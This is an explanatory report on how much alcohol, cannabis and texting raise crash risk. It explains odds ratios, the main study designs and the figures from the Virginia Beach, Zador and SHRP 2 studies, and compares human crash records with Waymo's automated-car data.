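# Drunk, distracted and drowsy driving, and how their risks compare with automated driving

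## What is being compared, and how is crash risk measured?

Drunk, distracted and drowsy driving all make an ordinarily competent driver more likely to crash, and researchers have spent decades measuring by how much. Drunk driving means driving with enough alcohol in the blood to impair the driver. Most US states set the legal limit at a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.08 grams per decilitre. Distracted driving covers anything that takes a driver's eyes, hands or thoughts away from driving, and texting does this to all three. Drowsy driving results from too little sleep or too many hours awake.

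People often present automated driving as the cure for drunk, distracted and drowsy driving, because a computer doesn't drink, text or get tired. David Harkey is president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. He said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars, at the small scale on which they operate, are safer than people, who may be impaired, tired or inattentive.

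The comparison covers three different kinds of driving. The natural comparison for a drunk or exhausted driver is a similar driver, or the same one, when sober or rested. A driver who uses partial automation is supervising a machine, so the crash record reflects the performance of both. A driverless car operates without a person and has no sober or rested state to serve as a baseline, so its crash record is meaningful only when compared with that of a group of human drivers. Which group to use is a separate question.

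### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale of driving automation. In practice, its levels differ in who must watch the road. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise work this way. At Level 3, the system drives without constant supervision in specified conditions, but a person must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. Such cars are very rare, according to IIHS. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions, and no human supervises. Waymo's robotaxis are the main example. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere, in any conditions, without human input, but none exists yet.

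An automation level describes how a car is running at a given moment, and it can change, as when a driver switches off partial automation. Of the 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that IIHS judged serious enough for a report to the police, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 with a person supervising. A raw count of "crashes involving self-driving cars" combines driverless and supervised crashes.

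### Exposure, rates and ratios

Crash counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much driving produced them. For example, deaths in US truck crashes fell steeply between 2008 and 2009, but the National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) notes that most observers attribute the drop to the recession, which took trucks off the road. Exposure is the amount of driving done in a given condition, usually measured in miles. The crash involvement rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes, regardless of fault, per million miles of exposure. A fleet with 30 involvements in 10 million miles has a rate of 3.

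US companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes but not their mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, so IIHS could calculate a rate for Waymo but for no other company. Risk per mile also depends on driving conditions, and is higher on a wet road at night than on a dry road at noon. Analysts can account for this by splitting the data by weather, hour and road type, but splitting it too finely leaves too few crashes in each category to compare. Dividing crashes by miles also assumes that crashes rise in proportion to miles driven, which may not be true if traffic becomes denser.

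For drunk, distracted or drowsy driving, nobody keeps a log of the miles. Researchers therefore estimate a ratio. Relative risk is how many times likelier a crash is in one condition than in a reference condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town sees 100,000 car trips in a month:

| | Crash | No crash | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |
| Sober driver | 90 | 89,910 | 90,000 |

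The risk of a crash is 40 in 10,000 (0.4%) on a drunk trip and 90 in 90,000 (0.1%) on a sober one, so the relative risk is 4. The odds of a crash are the number of crashes divided by the number of trips without a crash, rather than by all trips. They are 40 ÷ 9,960 for drunk trips and 90 ÷ 89,910 for sober ones. Dividing the drunk odds by the sober odds gives an odds ratio of 4.01.

The two measures nearly agree because crashes are so rare that the number of trips without a crash is almost the same as the total number of trips. The odds ratio equals the relative risk multiplied by (1 − the sober risk) ÷ (1 − the drunk risk), and that fraction is close to 1 when both risks are small. If crashes were a hundred times more common, at 40% of drunk trips and 10% of sober ones, the relative risk would still be 4 but the odds ratio would be 6. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving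 Study Data* (2014) supports using the odds ratio to approximate the relative risk when an outcome's probability is under 5%, while other traffic researchers accept 10%, and the probability of a crash is far below both limits.

Crash studies report odds ratios because researchers can't watch 100,000 trips, and an odds ratio stays accurate when they test only a sample of the drivers who didn't crash. Suppose a team in the invented town finds all 130 crashed drivers but tests only one in a hundred of the rest, which gives about 100 drunk and 899 sober drivers who did not crash. In this sample, 40 of 140 drunk drivers and 90 of 989 sober ones crashed, a risk ratio of about 3.1, which is wrong for the town. The odds ratio, (40 ÷ 100) ÷ (90 ÷ 899), is still 4.0, the same as for the whole town. Studies usually add a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.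 If the range includes 1, the condition may make no difference.

### How researchers choose the drivers to compare

The cleanest test would randomly assign drivers to drink, text or go without sleep in real traffic, but that would be too dangerous. Laboratory studies can randomize sleep loss, but they measure reaction times and simulated driving, so evidence on real crashes has to come from observation. Observational studies are prone to confounding, in which another factor accompanies the condition under study and also causes crashes. For example, tired driving and drunk driving both often happen at night, so a study of fatigue that ignores alcohol will attribute some crashes caused by alcohol to tiredness.

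**Roadside case-control studies** start from crashes and then find comparison drivers. For *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (2016), Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues kept a team on call for 20 months in Virginia Beach, Virginia. The team went to crash scenes and asked drivers for breath, saliva and blood samples. A week later, it returned to each location at the same hour and recruited two drivers traveling in the same direction for each driver who had crashed. This design provides chemical measurements for both groups and controls for location and time.

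The weak point is recruiting controls who represent the drivers on the road, a difficulty that Kim and Mooney (2016) single out in *The epidemiologic principles underlying traffic safety study designs*. If control drivers who have been drinking are more likely to refuse a breath test, the control group looks more sober than drivers on the road actually are, and the odds ratio comes out too high. In the Virginia Beach study, about 96% of eligible control drivers gave a breath sample, compared with 89% of eligible crash drivers. If the crash drivers who gave no sample had drunk more than those who did, the study understated the risk.

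Matching drivers by place and time also leaves other differences between them. Drivers who tested positive for THC, the active ingredient of cannabis, had a raw odds ratio of 1.25 for crashing. The ratio fell to 1.00 after Lacey and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and alcohol, and age explained most of the change.

A breath test cannot show whether a driver was texting, and no equivalent test exists for tiredness. Drivers who survive a crash may not know how drowsy they were, and they have reason to play it down.

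**Naturalistic driving studies** avoid part of this problem by filming drivers. The largest in the United States, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), put cameras and sensors in the vehicles of about 3,600 volunteers at six sites between 2010 and 2013. *Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) reports that software flagged about 700,000 suspicious events, such as hard braking or swerving, and trained reviewers watched the video of each to find roughly 1,500 collisions. The footage shows what a driver's hands and eyes were doing in the seconds before impact, so researchers don't have to rely on the driver's memory or honesty.

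Video is a poor guide to a driver's mental or physical state. An analysis of early SHRP 2 data for the National Academies included just three events in the category "lost in thought", and too few drunk or drugged drivers to study. Serious crashes are also scarce, with only 120 in the whole of SHRP 2, which tempts researchers to add near-crashes. The result depends, too, on what researchers count as normal driving. A phone task will usually look worse when compared with driving alert, sober and doing nothing else than when compared with driving in general, which includes people eating, arguing and adjusting the heating.

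**Case-crossover studies** compare each driver with themselves at another time. *Role of mobile phones in motor vehicle crashes resulting in hospital attendance* (McEvoy et al., 2005) studied 456 drivers in Perth, Western Australia, who went to hospital after a crash, and compared their phone use at the time of the crash with their phone use on trips at the same hour in the week before. Suppose each driver has one comparison trip, and 30 drivers were on the phone only at the time of the crash, 10 were on the phone only during the earlier trip, and the rest did the same both times. Only the drivers whose phone use differed count toward the odds ratio, which is 30 ÷ 10, or 3.

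Age, skill and appetite for risk cancel out because the driver is the same on both occasions. Owens and colleagues describe an analysis of an earlier naturalistic study in which the odds ratio for complex side tasks fell from 3.1 when researchers compared different drivers to 2.1 when they compared each driver with himself or herself. The design suits brief, intermittent conditions such as a phone call, but it is much less informative about lasting ones. In *A comparison of pharmacoepidemiological study designs in medication use and traffic safety research*, a case-control analysis linked anti-anxiety drugs to a higher crash risk (odds ratio 1.54), while a case-crossover analysis of the same population found no such link (0.95 for regular users). The illness or temperament of the people who take these drugs may have produced the first result. The second may have arisen because people who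 take a pill every day have taken it on both occasions, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

The other problem is that drivers must recall the comparison period and must actually have been driving during it. In *A case-crossover study of alcohol consumption, meals and the risk of road traffic crashes*, only 40% of the patients had been driving 24 hours before their crash, and only 16% six hours before. Someone who was not driving cannot have been using a phone at the wheel, so if researchers wrongly count that period as driving, they underestimate how common phone use is in ordinary driving and overestimate the crash risk. Young (2014), in *An Unbiased Estimate of the Relative Crash Risk of Cell Phone Conversation*, argues that the best-known phone studies, including McEvoy's, make this error. Video shows whether the person was driving, but some crashes have no suitable comparison trip.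 Owens and colleagues tried to match each SHRP 2 crash to the same driver's trips in similar traffic, weather and light, and had to drop 182 of 748 crashes because they found no match, often because the driver was out at an hour or on a road unusual for that person.

**Culpability studies** use only drivers from crash records. They compare drivers who were at fault with those who were not, to see whether a factor such as alcohol is more common among those at fault. France tests drivers after fatal crashes, and Lenguerrand, Martin and colleagues had data on 10,748 tested drivers for *Limits of the quasi-induced exposure method*. Whoever assigns fault must consider only the driving, such as a missed red light or late braking. If they count drinking itself as evidence of fault, the study will greatly overestimate alcohol's effect, according to *Cannabis, alcohol and fatal road accidents*.

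The method treats drivers who were not at fault as a random sample of drivers on the road. *Syncope and subsequent traffic crash*, a study of drivers who had fainted, calls this assumption unverifiable, and Dufournet (2018), in *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer*, argues that it is false for alcohol. Drinking makes people drive faster, and speed makes a crash severe enough to enter the records. The not-at-fault drivers in those records were therefore more likely than drivers in general to have been speeding, and so to have been drinking. This makes them too similar to the at-fault drivers, and the odds ratio comes out too low. In Dufournet's calculations, which use assumed probabilities and no crash data, the true odds ratio ranged from about the same as the estimate to five times as high. For a condition that slows drivers down, as cannabis may, the estimate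 would be too high.

### What counts as a crash

Studies also differ in which crashes they count. About 42% of the collisions in SHRP 2 were tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn, and Owens and colleagues left them out. Two-thirds of the Virginia Beach crashes damaged only property, and 15 of the 2,682 were fatal. Other researchers start with people who were treated in hospital or killed after a crash.

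A condition can raise the risk of one outcome more than another. Alcohol makes crashes more likely and injuries worse, so its odds ratio tends to be higher for more severe crashes. Lacey and colleagues found that drivers with a BAC of 0.08 had about four times the sober risk of a police-reported crash. They also summarize the European research project DRUID, which put the risk of serious injury or death at 5 to 30 times the sober risk for a BAC between 0.08 and 0.12. Differences in method account for some of that gap. For phone use, Owens and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the odds ratios for minor and more severe crashes, though their numbers were small.

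Near-crash data may understate how much distraction raises crash risk. In SHRP 2, as *Crashing Left vs. Right* explains, a near-crash is an event in which someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision. A driver looking at a phone may never brake, so distracted drivers may be more common among crashes than among near-crashes. The National Academies analysis is consistent with this explanation, with an odds ratio for distraction of 3.0 for crashes and 1.6 for near-crashes, although the confidence intervals overlap.

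Differences in reporting also make it hard to compare automated cars with human drivers. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, while companies had to report automated-car crashes as minor as a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, IIHS judged that only 22% were the kind a person would normally report. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would make automated cars look far worse than they are.

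Even two odds ratios for the same outcome may cover different stretches of driving. The figure for alcohol applies to the whole trip, because the driver is drunk throughout, while the figure for texting in a naturalistic study applies only to the few seconds spent texting. If texting doubled the risk and a driver did it for 5% of a trip, the risk for the whole trip would rise by about 5%, whereas a BAC that quadrupled the risk would quadruple it for the whole trip.

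## How much does alcohol raise the risk of a crash?

Alcohol has been studied for longer than texting or tiredness because a breath test can measure it in seconds. The test gives a number, so researchers can plot crash risk against BAC instead of only comparing drunk drivers with sober ones. At a BAC of 0.08, a driver is four times as likely as a sober driver to have a police-reported crash. The risk of dying rises much faster with BAC, partly because of alcohol itself and partly because of which crashes and drivers researchers count.

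### What alcohol does to a driver

Alcohol starts to impair driving well below the legal limit. *Relative Risk of Fatal Crash Involvement by BAC, Age, and Gender* (Zador, Krawchuk and Voas, 2000) cites laboratory studies in which volunteers who took measured doses lost some driving-related skill at a BAC of 0.02, roughly the effect of one drink. The ability to divide attention is among the first to decline, so even a small dose makes it harder to hold a lane, watch the car ahead and notice a child near the kerb all at once.

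At a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.05, most volunteers do significantly worse than when sober on tests of eyesight, vigilance, coordination and information processing, according to Fell and Voas (2003). *0.05 BAC Per Se* (2026), a brief from the American motorists' organization AAA, also lists trouble steering and tracking moving objects, and a weaker response to emergencies. By 0.08, even experienced drinkers are substantially worse at braking, steering and changing lanes. Reactions also slow as the dose rises, and the delay is clear by about 0.10. A car at 60 miles per hour covers 88 feet a second, so with a quarter-second delay it travels another 22 feet before the driver touches the brake.

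A sober driver with slow reactions can compensate by slowing down and leaving a larger gap to the car ahead. Drinkers are less likely to do so because alcohol also impairs their judgment of speed and risk. They tend to drive faster even though they need more time to react.

### The roadside studies

The first convincing estimate of how this impairment affects real crashes came from Grand Rapids, Michigan, where Robert Borkenstein and colleagues compared the BACs of drivers who had crashed with those of other drivers at the same places and times. They reported in 1964 that crash risk was higher at a BAC of about 0.04 and rose rapidly from 0.10 upward, according to Lacey and colleagues.

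In the Grand Rapids curve, drivers with a BAC of 0.01 to 0.03 crashed less often than drivers with no alcohol. Zador and colleagues note that this dip disappears when analysts account for how often each driver drinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frequent drinkers crash on 1.0 of every 1,000 trips when sober and 1.2 at a BAC of 0.02, while people who seldom drink crash on 2.0 when sober and 3.0 at 0.02. Alcohol raises the risk in both groups. But if each group makes half of the sober trips, and frequent drinkers make 90% of the trips at 0.02, the average risk per 1,000 trips is 1.5 when sober and 1.38 at 0.02, so a little alcohol appears to protect drivers.

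Later work on who caused the crashes supports the view that alcohol was responsible for the rise in crash risk at higher BACs. The researcher Paul Hurst found no increase in risk with BAC among drivers who had crashed through no fault of their own. This is expected if alcohol causes crashes by impairing drivers, since a drunk driver waiting at a red light is no more likely than a sober one to be hit from behind.

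Between 1997 and 1999, a second team ran a larger study in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. The study covered 2,871 crashes of all severities, with 4,919 crash drivers and 10,066 controls (Compton, Blomberg and colleagues, 2002, *Crash risk of alcohol impaired driving*). The team matched two controls to each crash driver, as the Virginia Beach team later did.

The team also tried to correct for drivers who gave no breath sample. According to *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving*, the project's final report, 97.9% of control drivers gave a sample, compared with 91.7% of the crash drivers available for testing. When drivers who fled the scene are included, the share of crash drivers who gave a sample falls to 81.3%.

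The researchers estimated some of the missing BACs using a passive sensor, which detects alcohol in the air near a driver's face. They also added hit-and-run drivers to the analysis. According to NHTSA's *Alcohol and Highway Safety*, a review by the US federal road safety agency, risk began to rise at a BAC of 0.05 to 0.06 before these corrections. Afterward, the increase was statistically significant at 0.04, and the whole curve was steeper. *Alcohol and driving* (2023), a meta-analysis of 60 studies, attributes most of the change to the missing drivers. Adjusting only for age, gender and similar traits made little difference.

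In Virginia Beach, Lacey and colleagues obtained breath samples from 3,353 crash drivers and 6,868 control drivers. Of the crash drivers, 95 (2.83%) had a BAC of 0.08 or more, compared with 26 (0.38%) of the controls. The raw odds ratio for drivers at or above 0.08, relative to drivers with no alcohol, is about 7.7. The estimate for a driver at exactly 0.08 is lower, about 4, because the first group includes drivers far above that level.

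Only 18 crash drivers and 23 controls had a BAC between 0.05 and 0.08, so the estimates in that range depend heavily on the formula the researchers fitted to the data. At 0.10, their formula gives a relative risk of 5.64, while the type of model used in the Long Beach and Fort Lauderdale study gives 2.66. Lacey and colleagues prefer their formula because it fits the data better. Most of the differences between the two studies are within the margin of error. Below 0.05, the Virginia Beach data provide no clear evidence of extra risk, and the fitted curve dips as the Grand Rapids curve did, with a relative risk of 0.54 at a BAC of 0.01.

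The Virginia Beach figures are probably too low at high BACs. The team had to exclude drivers who were too impaired to give informed consent, and those among them who had crashed were presumably very drunk.

### The risk of a fatal crash

Roadside studies record too few deaths to produce a separate risk curve for fatal crashes. Zador and colleagues instead took their cases from the national register of fatal crashes for 1995 and 1996. Their controls were 5,820 drivers who gave breath samples in a 1996 national roadside survey. The survey ran on Friday and Saturday nights between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., so the researchers kept only fatal crashes from weekend nights. Where the register lacked a driver's BAC, they used a statistical estimate.

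In the data before any modeling, drivers with a BAC of 0.15 or more made up 0.6% of weekend-night drivers in the survey, after weighting, but 55% of drivers who died in single-vehicle crashes. Sober drivers made up 84% of the survey and 18% of the deaths.

Zador and colleagues then fitted an exponential curve, in which relative risk = exp(*b* × BAC). The coefficient *b* sets how steeply the risk rises and differs by age and, for the youngest drivers, by sex. For drivers aged 21 to 34 it is 0.029 for each 0.001 of BAC, so at a BAC of 0.13 the relative risk of dying in a single-vehicle crash is exp(0.029 × 130), or about 43. Each additional 0.02 of BAC multiplies the risk by about 1.8 in this age group and by 2.4 among men aged 16 to 20.

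The table shows these risks alongside the Virginia Beach estimates, which adjust for age and gender. The last three columns come from the formula in Zador and colleagues. Each figure compares drivers who had been drinking with sober drivers in the same group.

| BAC | Any police-reported crash (Lacey and colleagues) | Death in a single-vehicle crash, age 35 and over | Death in a single-vehicle crash, age 21–34 | Death in a single-vehicle crash, men aged 16–20 |
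|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.08 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 10 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 5.6 | 15 | 18 | 80 |
| 0.12 | 7.8 | 26 | 32 | 190 |
| 0.15 | 12 | 58 | 76 | 720 |

Very drunk young men clearly face an enormous risk, but nobody has measured it precisely, and the largest numbers in the last column are extrapolations. The roadside survey included 625 men aged 16 to 20, and only two of them had a BAC of 0.10 or more. At 0.09, the published estimate for this group is 52, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 164. At 0.22, the estimate is 15,560, with an interval of about 900 to more than 250,000.

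Risk estimates at very low BACs also need caution. Zador and colleagues estimated that adults with a BAC above zero but under 0.02 had about a 92% lower risk of dying in a single-vehicle crash than when sober, a reduction that so little alcohol cannot explain. They compare the result to the Grand Rapids dip, which researchers usually attribute to differences in alcohol tolerance.

Young drivers are also at higher risk when sober. Sober men aged 16 to 20 were 1.75 times as likely to die in a single-vehicle crash as sober men aged 21 to 34. At a BAC of 0.035, after a drink or two, the younger men's risk was 4.6 times their own sober risk, or about eight times that of sober men in the older group. By 2007, the difference between sober men in the two groups had grown to 3.4 times, according to NEJM Clinician. In the 1996 data, women under 21 had a much lower relative risk than men of the same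 age, at about 15 for a BAC of 0.09. By 2007, underage men and women had similar risks at each BAC, according to Medical Xpress (2012).

*Alcohol-Related Risk of Driver Fatalities in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Romano, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with data from 2013 and 2014. Sober drivers had become less likely to die since 2007, but alcohol's contribution to the risk had not fallen with it. Estimates of that contribution had stayed consistent for about two decades. Relative risk is a ratio, so it need not fall when driving becomes safer. If stronger car bodies halved the risk of death for drunk and sober drivers alike, the numbers in the table would not change.

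### Why the two curves differ

Much of the gap between the Virginia Beach figures and those for deaths comes from the type of crash. When a drunk driver hits a sober one, both count as crash drivers. The sober driver's BAC is typical of ordinary traffic, which pulls the odds ratio toward 1. This doesn't happen in single-vehicle crashes, which involve only one driver, but 84% of the Virginia Beach crashes involved more than one vehicle.

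Zador and colleagues also calculated the risk of being involved in any fatal crash, whether or not the driver died and regardless of the number of vehicles. For drivers aged 21 to 34 at a BAC of 0.09, it was 6.3 times the sober risk, compared with 13.4 times for dying in a single-vehicle crash. The Virginia Beach figure at 0.09 is 4.7, so counting crashes more similarly closes most of the gap at this BAC. However, Zador and colleagues' model fitted multi-vehicle crashes poorly, and they consider 6.3 a conservative estimate.

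*Alcohol and driving* combines 393 estimates and finds that risk rises almost exponentially with BAC for crashes of all kinds, but far more steeply for death or serious injury. For a BAC between 0.12 and 0.20, it puts the odds ratio for death or serious injury at 243, with a wide margin of error. Alcohol can make crashes more severe because drinkers drive faster and may brake late or not at all, so they hit harder. Some also do not wear a seat belt.

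Drinkers also fare worse once they reach hospital. In *Alcohol intoxication and its influence on road traffic accidents*, a 2026 study from Pondicherry, India, 79 of 144 injured drivers who tested positive for alcohol died (55%), compared with 19 of 97 who tested negative (20%). The study included only crash victims, so it cannot show whether alcohol caused their crashes. These counts also cannot separate the effect of a harder impact from any effect of alcohol on the body's ability to survive one.

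### How much is due to the kind of person who drives drunk?

People who drive drunk differ from other drivers even when they are sober. Hingson and Winter (2003), in *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving*, report that alcohol-related fatal crashes disproportionately involve people who have drinking problems, have previous drunk-driving convictions or were not wearing a seat belt. Some of these people would take risks even without drinking, so a simple comparison with sober drivers overstates alcohol's effect.

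Differences in seat belt use can explain only a limited part of drunk drivers' higher risk of death. A belt roughly halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, so even if every sober driver wore one and no drunk driver did, the difference would only about double drunk drivers' relative risk of death. At a BAC of 0.10, that relative risk is 15 or more.

Speed is harder to classify as a confounder or an effect of alcohol. Analysts should adjust for it if a driver would have gone just as fast sober, but if drinking caused the speeding, adjusting would wrongly remove part of alcohol's effect. Crash records cannot show how someone would have driven without a drink. *Alcohol and driving* found that adjusted odds ratios averaged 13% lower than unadjusted ones from the same studies, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the studies adjusted for different factors, and none could adjust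 fully for temperament.

Evidence from the Nordic countries suggests that drivers' temperament and habits matter a good deal. Studies there find odds ratios about three times as high as those found elsewhere, after allowing for BAC and crash severity, though alcohol presumably impairs people equally in both places. *Alcohol and driving* offers the explanation that drunk driving is rarer in the Nordic countries, so the people who still do it are more likely to have health problems or to behave recklessly in other ways.

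The same problem affects the figures for young drivers. *The relationship between blood alcohol concentration (BAC), age, and crash risk* finds that alcohol and youth together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Inexperience with both driving and drinking probably makes young people more vulnerable to a given dose. But Americans under 21 can't legally buy alcohol, and those who drink and drive anyway may be unusually willing to take risks.

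Differences between people who drink and drive and people who don't cannot explain most of the added risk. Laboratory volunteers get worse at driving tasks when researchers give them alcohol, whatever their temperament. Zador and colleagues also cite considerable evidence that US states reduced fatal crashes by cutting the limit from 0.10 to 0.08, and Fell and Voas report fewer alcohol-related deaths in several countries that went from 0.08 to 0.05. Getting the same people to drink less before driving would not save lives if the danger came only from their characters. Utah is the only US state with a limit of 0.05, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*.

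The table therefore shows the danger that drunk drivers pose as a group better than it shows how one drink would affect a cautious person. For a typical adult at 0.08, four times a sober driver's risk of a police-reported crash is a reasonable central estimate. It could be too high because people who drive drunk may be riskier drivers even when sober, or too low because the drunkest drivers avoided the test.

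### Cannabis and other drugs

Drug tests are much less informative about impairment than breath tests for alcohol. THC can remain in the body after its effects have worn off, so a driver who tests positive may no longer be impaired. In Virginia Beach, 7.6% of crash drivers and 6.1% of controls tested positive for THC, but the apparent extra risk disappeared after adjustment for age, alcohol and other factors. The confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio, 0.83 to 1.22, makes a large increase in risk unlikely for THC-positive drivers as a group, but a driver who has just smoked could still face a higher risk. Sedatives, opioid painkillers, stimulants and antidepressants showed no significant effect on crash risk either.

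Other researchers have found that cannabis raises the risk. Lacey and colleagues describe a 2012 review in which Asbridge and colleagues pooled nine studies and obtained an odds ratio of 1.92 overall and 2.10 for fatal collisions. Some of the studies relied on drivers' reports of their own cannabis use, and the effect tends to be smaller or absent in better-controlled research. In Auckland, New Zealand, for example, recent cannabis use had an odds ratio of 3.9 for crash injury after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and other background factors, but 0.8 after they also adjusted for drinking, speed, seat belts and sleepiness.

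Two teams compared US fatal crashes from 2007 with that year's national roadside survey. One found that cannabis multiplied the risk of a fatal crash by 1.83, and the other found no increase. Lacey and colleagues warn that the drug data in the fatal-crash register are too limited to estimate such risks reliably.

The evidence on combining cannabis with alcohol is also divided. In Virginia Beach, drivers with a BAC of 0.05 or more had an adjusted odds ratio of 6.75 if they had taken no drugs and 5.34 if they had taken any drug, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk*, which compares 1,944 drivers in fatal crashes with 7,719 controls, reports adjusted odds ratios of 1.76 for cannabis alone, 58 for a BAC of 0.08 or more alone, and 103 for both.

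The last figure is almost exactly 1.76 × 58, as it would be if each substance multiplied the risk independently. Such a close match may partly result from the statistical model, and the study has the same weaknesses as other work on drugs in fatal crashes. But if the numbers are right, cannabis adds 0.76 times a sober driver's fatal-crash risk for someone who hasn't been drinking, and about 45 times that risk for someone already over the limit.

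## How much does texting raise the risk of a crash?

Published odds ratios for texting while driving range from about 2 to 23. The drivers in these studies used their phones in much the same way, but researchers counted different events as dangerous and compared texting with different kinds of driving. In the study with the closest matching, texting roughly doubled the odds of a crash while the driver was doing it. The highest figure comes from truck drivers, and very few of the events counted were crashes.

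### What texting does to a driver

Texting occupies the driver's eyes, hands and mind, but looking away probably matters most, because a driver can't react to brake lights without seeing them. *Driver Distraction in Commercial Vehicle Operations* (Olson, Hanowski and colleagues, 2009) reviewed six-second video clips of truck drivers. Texting drivers looked away from the road ahead for an average of 4.6 of the six seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds during routine driving.

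A truck going 55 miles per hour travels about 371 feet in 4.6 seconds (55 × 5,280 ÷ 3,600 × 4.6). FMCSA's *Driver Distraction in Commercial Vehicle Operations*, the US truck safety regulator's brief on the study, compares this to driving the length of a football field without looking at the road. The comparison is accurate only for a single unbroken glance, and the 4.6 seconds is the total time spent looking away, so some drivers may have looked up in between.

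In *Effects of Distraction Type, Driver Age, and Roadway Environment on Reaction Times*, Higgins, Avelar and Chrysler measured the resulting delay in 249 incidents from SHRP 2, the large US naturalistic study. Most were near-crashes with a vehicle ahead or approaching. Drivers who were texting or doing something similar on a phone had a median reaction time 40.5% longer than drivers not using one. The difference was about half a second, in which a car going 55 miles per hour travels about 40 feet. Once an incident had begun, the odds of crashing were 4.7 times as high for the texting group, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.7 to 13.2, because there were only 22 crashes.

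Dictating a message leaves a driver's hands free but still takes attention. Owens and colleagues cite a simulator experiment in which drivers held their speed and lane position less steadily when texting, whether they typed or spoke the message.

### The truck study behind "23 times"

The best-known figure for texting comes from the same truck study. Olson and colleagues combined video from 203 drivers and about 3 million miles of driving, and found 4,452 "safety-critical events". Only 21 were crashes, and 14 of those were collisions with deer or objects such as traffic cones. Another 197 were near-crashes, 3,019 were milder conflicts, and 1,215 were cases in which the truck drifted out of its lane.

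Drivers were texting in 31 of the 4,452 events and in 6 of 19,888 randomly chosen clips of routine driving. The odds ratio is (31 ÷ 4,421) ÷ (6 ÷ 19,882), or 23.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7 to 55.7. The interval is wide because texting was so rare in the data. Three more routine clips with texting would have lowered the ratio to about 15, and three fewer would have raised it to about 46.

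Lane drifting probably accounts for a good part of the result. Drivers looking at a phone tend to drift, often without coming close to hitting anything. Olson and colleagues found that drivers were doing something unrelated to driving, such as eating or texting, in 77.5% of lane deviations and 56.5% of routine clips, but in only 46.2% of near-crashes. These percentages don't isolate texting, but they show that a distraction's apparent danger can depend on which events are counted.

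The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), which ran the study, publicized it as a finding about crashes. VTTI's *April is Distracted Driving Awareness Month* describes a 23-fold increase in crash risk and says the message helped prompt a federal campaign against distracted driving. The regulator, FMCSA, was more careful in its evaluation of a rule against texting by truck and bus drivers. It called the study limited in scope and acknowledged that the agency lacked enough data directly linking texting to crashes of commercial vehicles. The study is good evidence that texting makes truck drivers drive badly, but it doesn't estimate how much texting raises their risk of crashing.

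### Estimates for car drivers

*Distracted driving and risk of road crashes among novice and experienced drivers* (Klauer et al., 2014) used video of 42 newly licensed teenagers and 109 adults driving cars. The teenagers' odds of a crash or near-crash were 3.9 times as high when they were texting (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.3). When drivers were dialing, the odds were 8.3 times as high for teenagers and 2.5 times as high for adults, which suggests that experience helps a driver cope with a brief distraction. The adults were filmed before texting became common, so the study didn't assess their risk from it.

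SHRP 2 recorded enough collisions for researchers to leave out near-crashes. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage. It compared the moments before each crash with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, sober and doing nothing but driving. The odds ratio was 6.1 for texting, 12.2 for dialing a hand-held phone and 2.7 for browsing on one. The analysis did not adjust for the driver's age, the traffic or any other factor that might affect crash risk.

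Owens and colleagues used the same SHRP 2 recordings but matched 566 crashes to 1,749 clips of the same drivers in similar conditions. The odds ratio for texting fell from 6.1 to 2.2 (confidence interval 1.07 to 4.63). Their reference condition, driving with no visible secondary task, was close to model driving, so it can't explain much of the drop. They attribute the drop to the matching, which controls for drivers' habits and the conditions on the road.

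| Study | Drivers | Events counted | Compared with | Odds ratio for texting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 203 truck drivers | Mostly minor conflicts and lane deviations; 21 crashes | Any driving without texting | 23.2 |
| Dingus and colleagues | Over 3,500 car drivers | 905 crashes | Alert, sober driving with no other task | 6.1 |
| National Academies | Car drivers in early SHRP 2 data | Rear-end crashes and near-crashes | Same driver, not texting | 5.6 |
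| Klauer and colleagues | 42 novice car drivers | Crashes and near-crashes | Driving with no other task | 3.9 |
| Owens and colleagues | Car drivers in SHRP 2 | 566 crashes | Same driver in similar conditions, with no other task | 2.2 |

The increase in risk also depends on the type of crash. For texting, dialing and similar phone tasks taken together, Owens and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.8 for all crashes, 3.2 for running off the road and 7.8 for rear-end crashes. The rear-end figure is very imprecise, with an interval of 1.7 to 37, but a high ratio makes sense because a driver looking at a phone may not see the car ahead brake. The National Academies analysis, which covered only rear-end conflicts, also found a high ratio for texting. The ratio for all crashes includes many that the driver using the phone did nothing to cause. These pull it toward 1, as crashes in which a drunk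 driver hits a sober one do in studies of alcohol.

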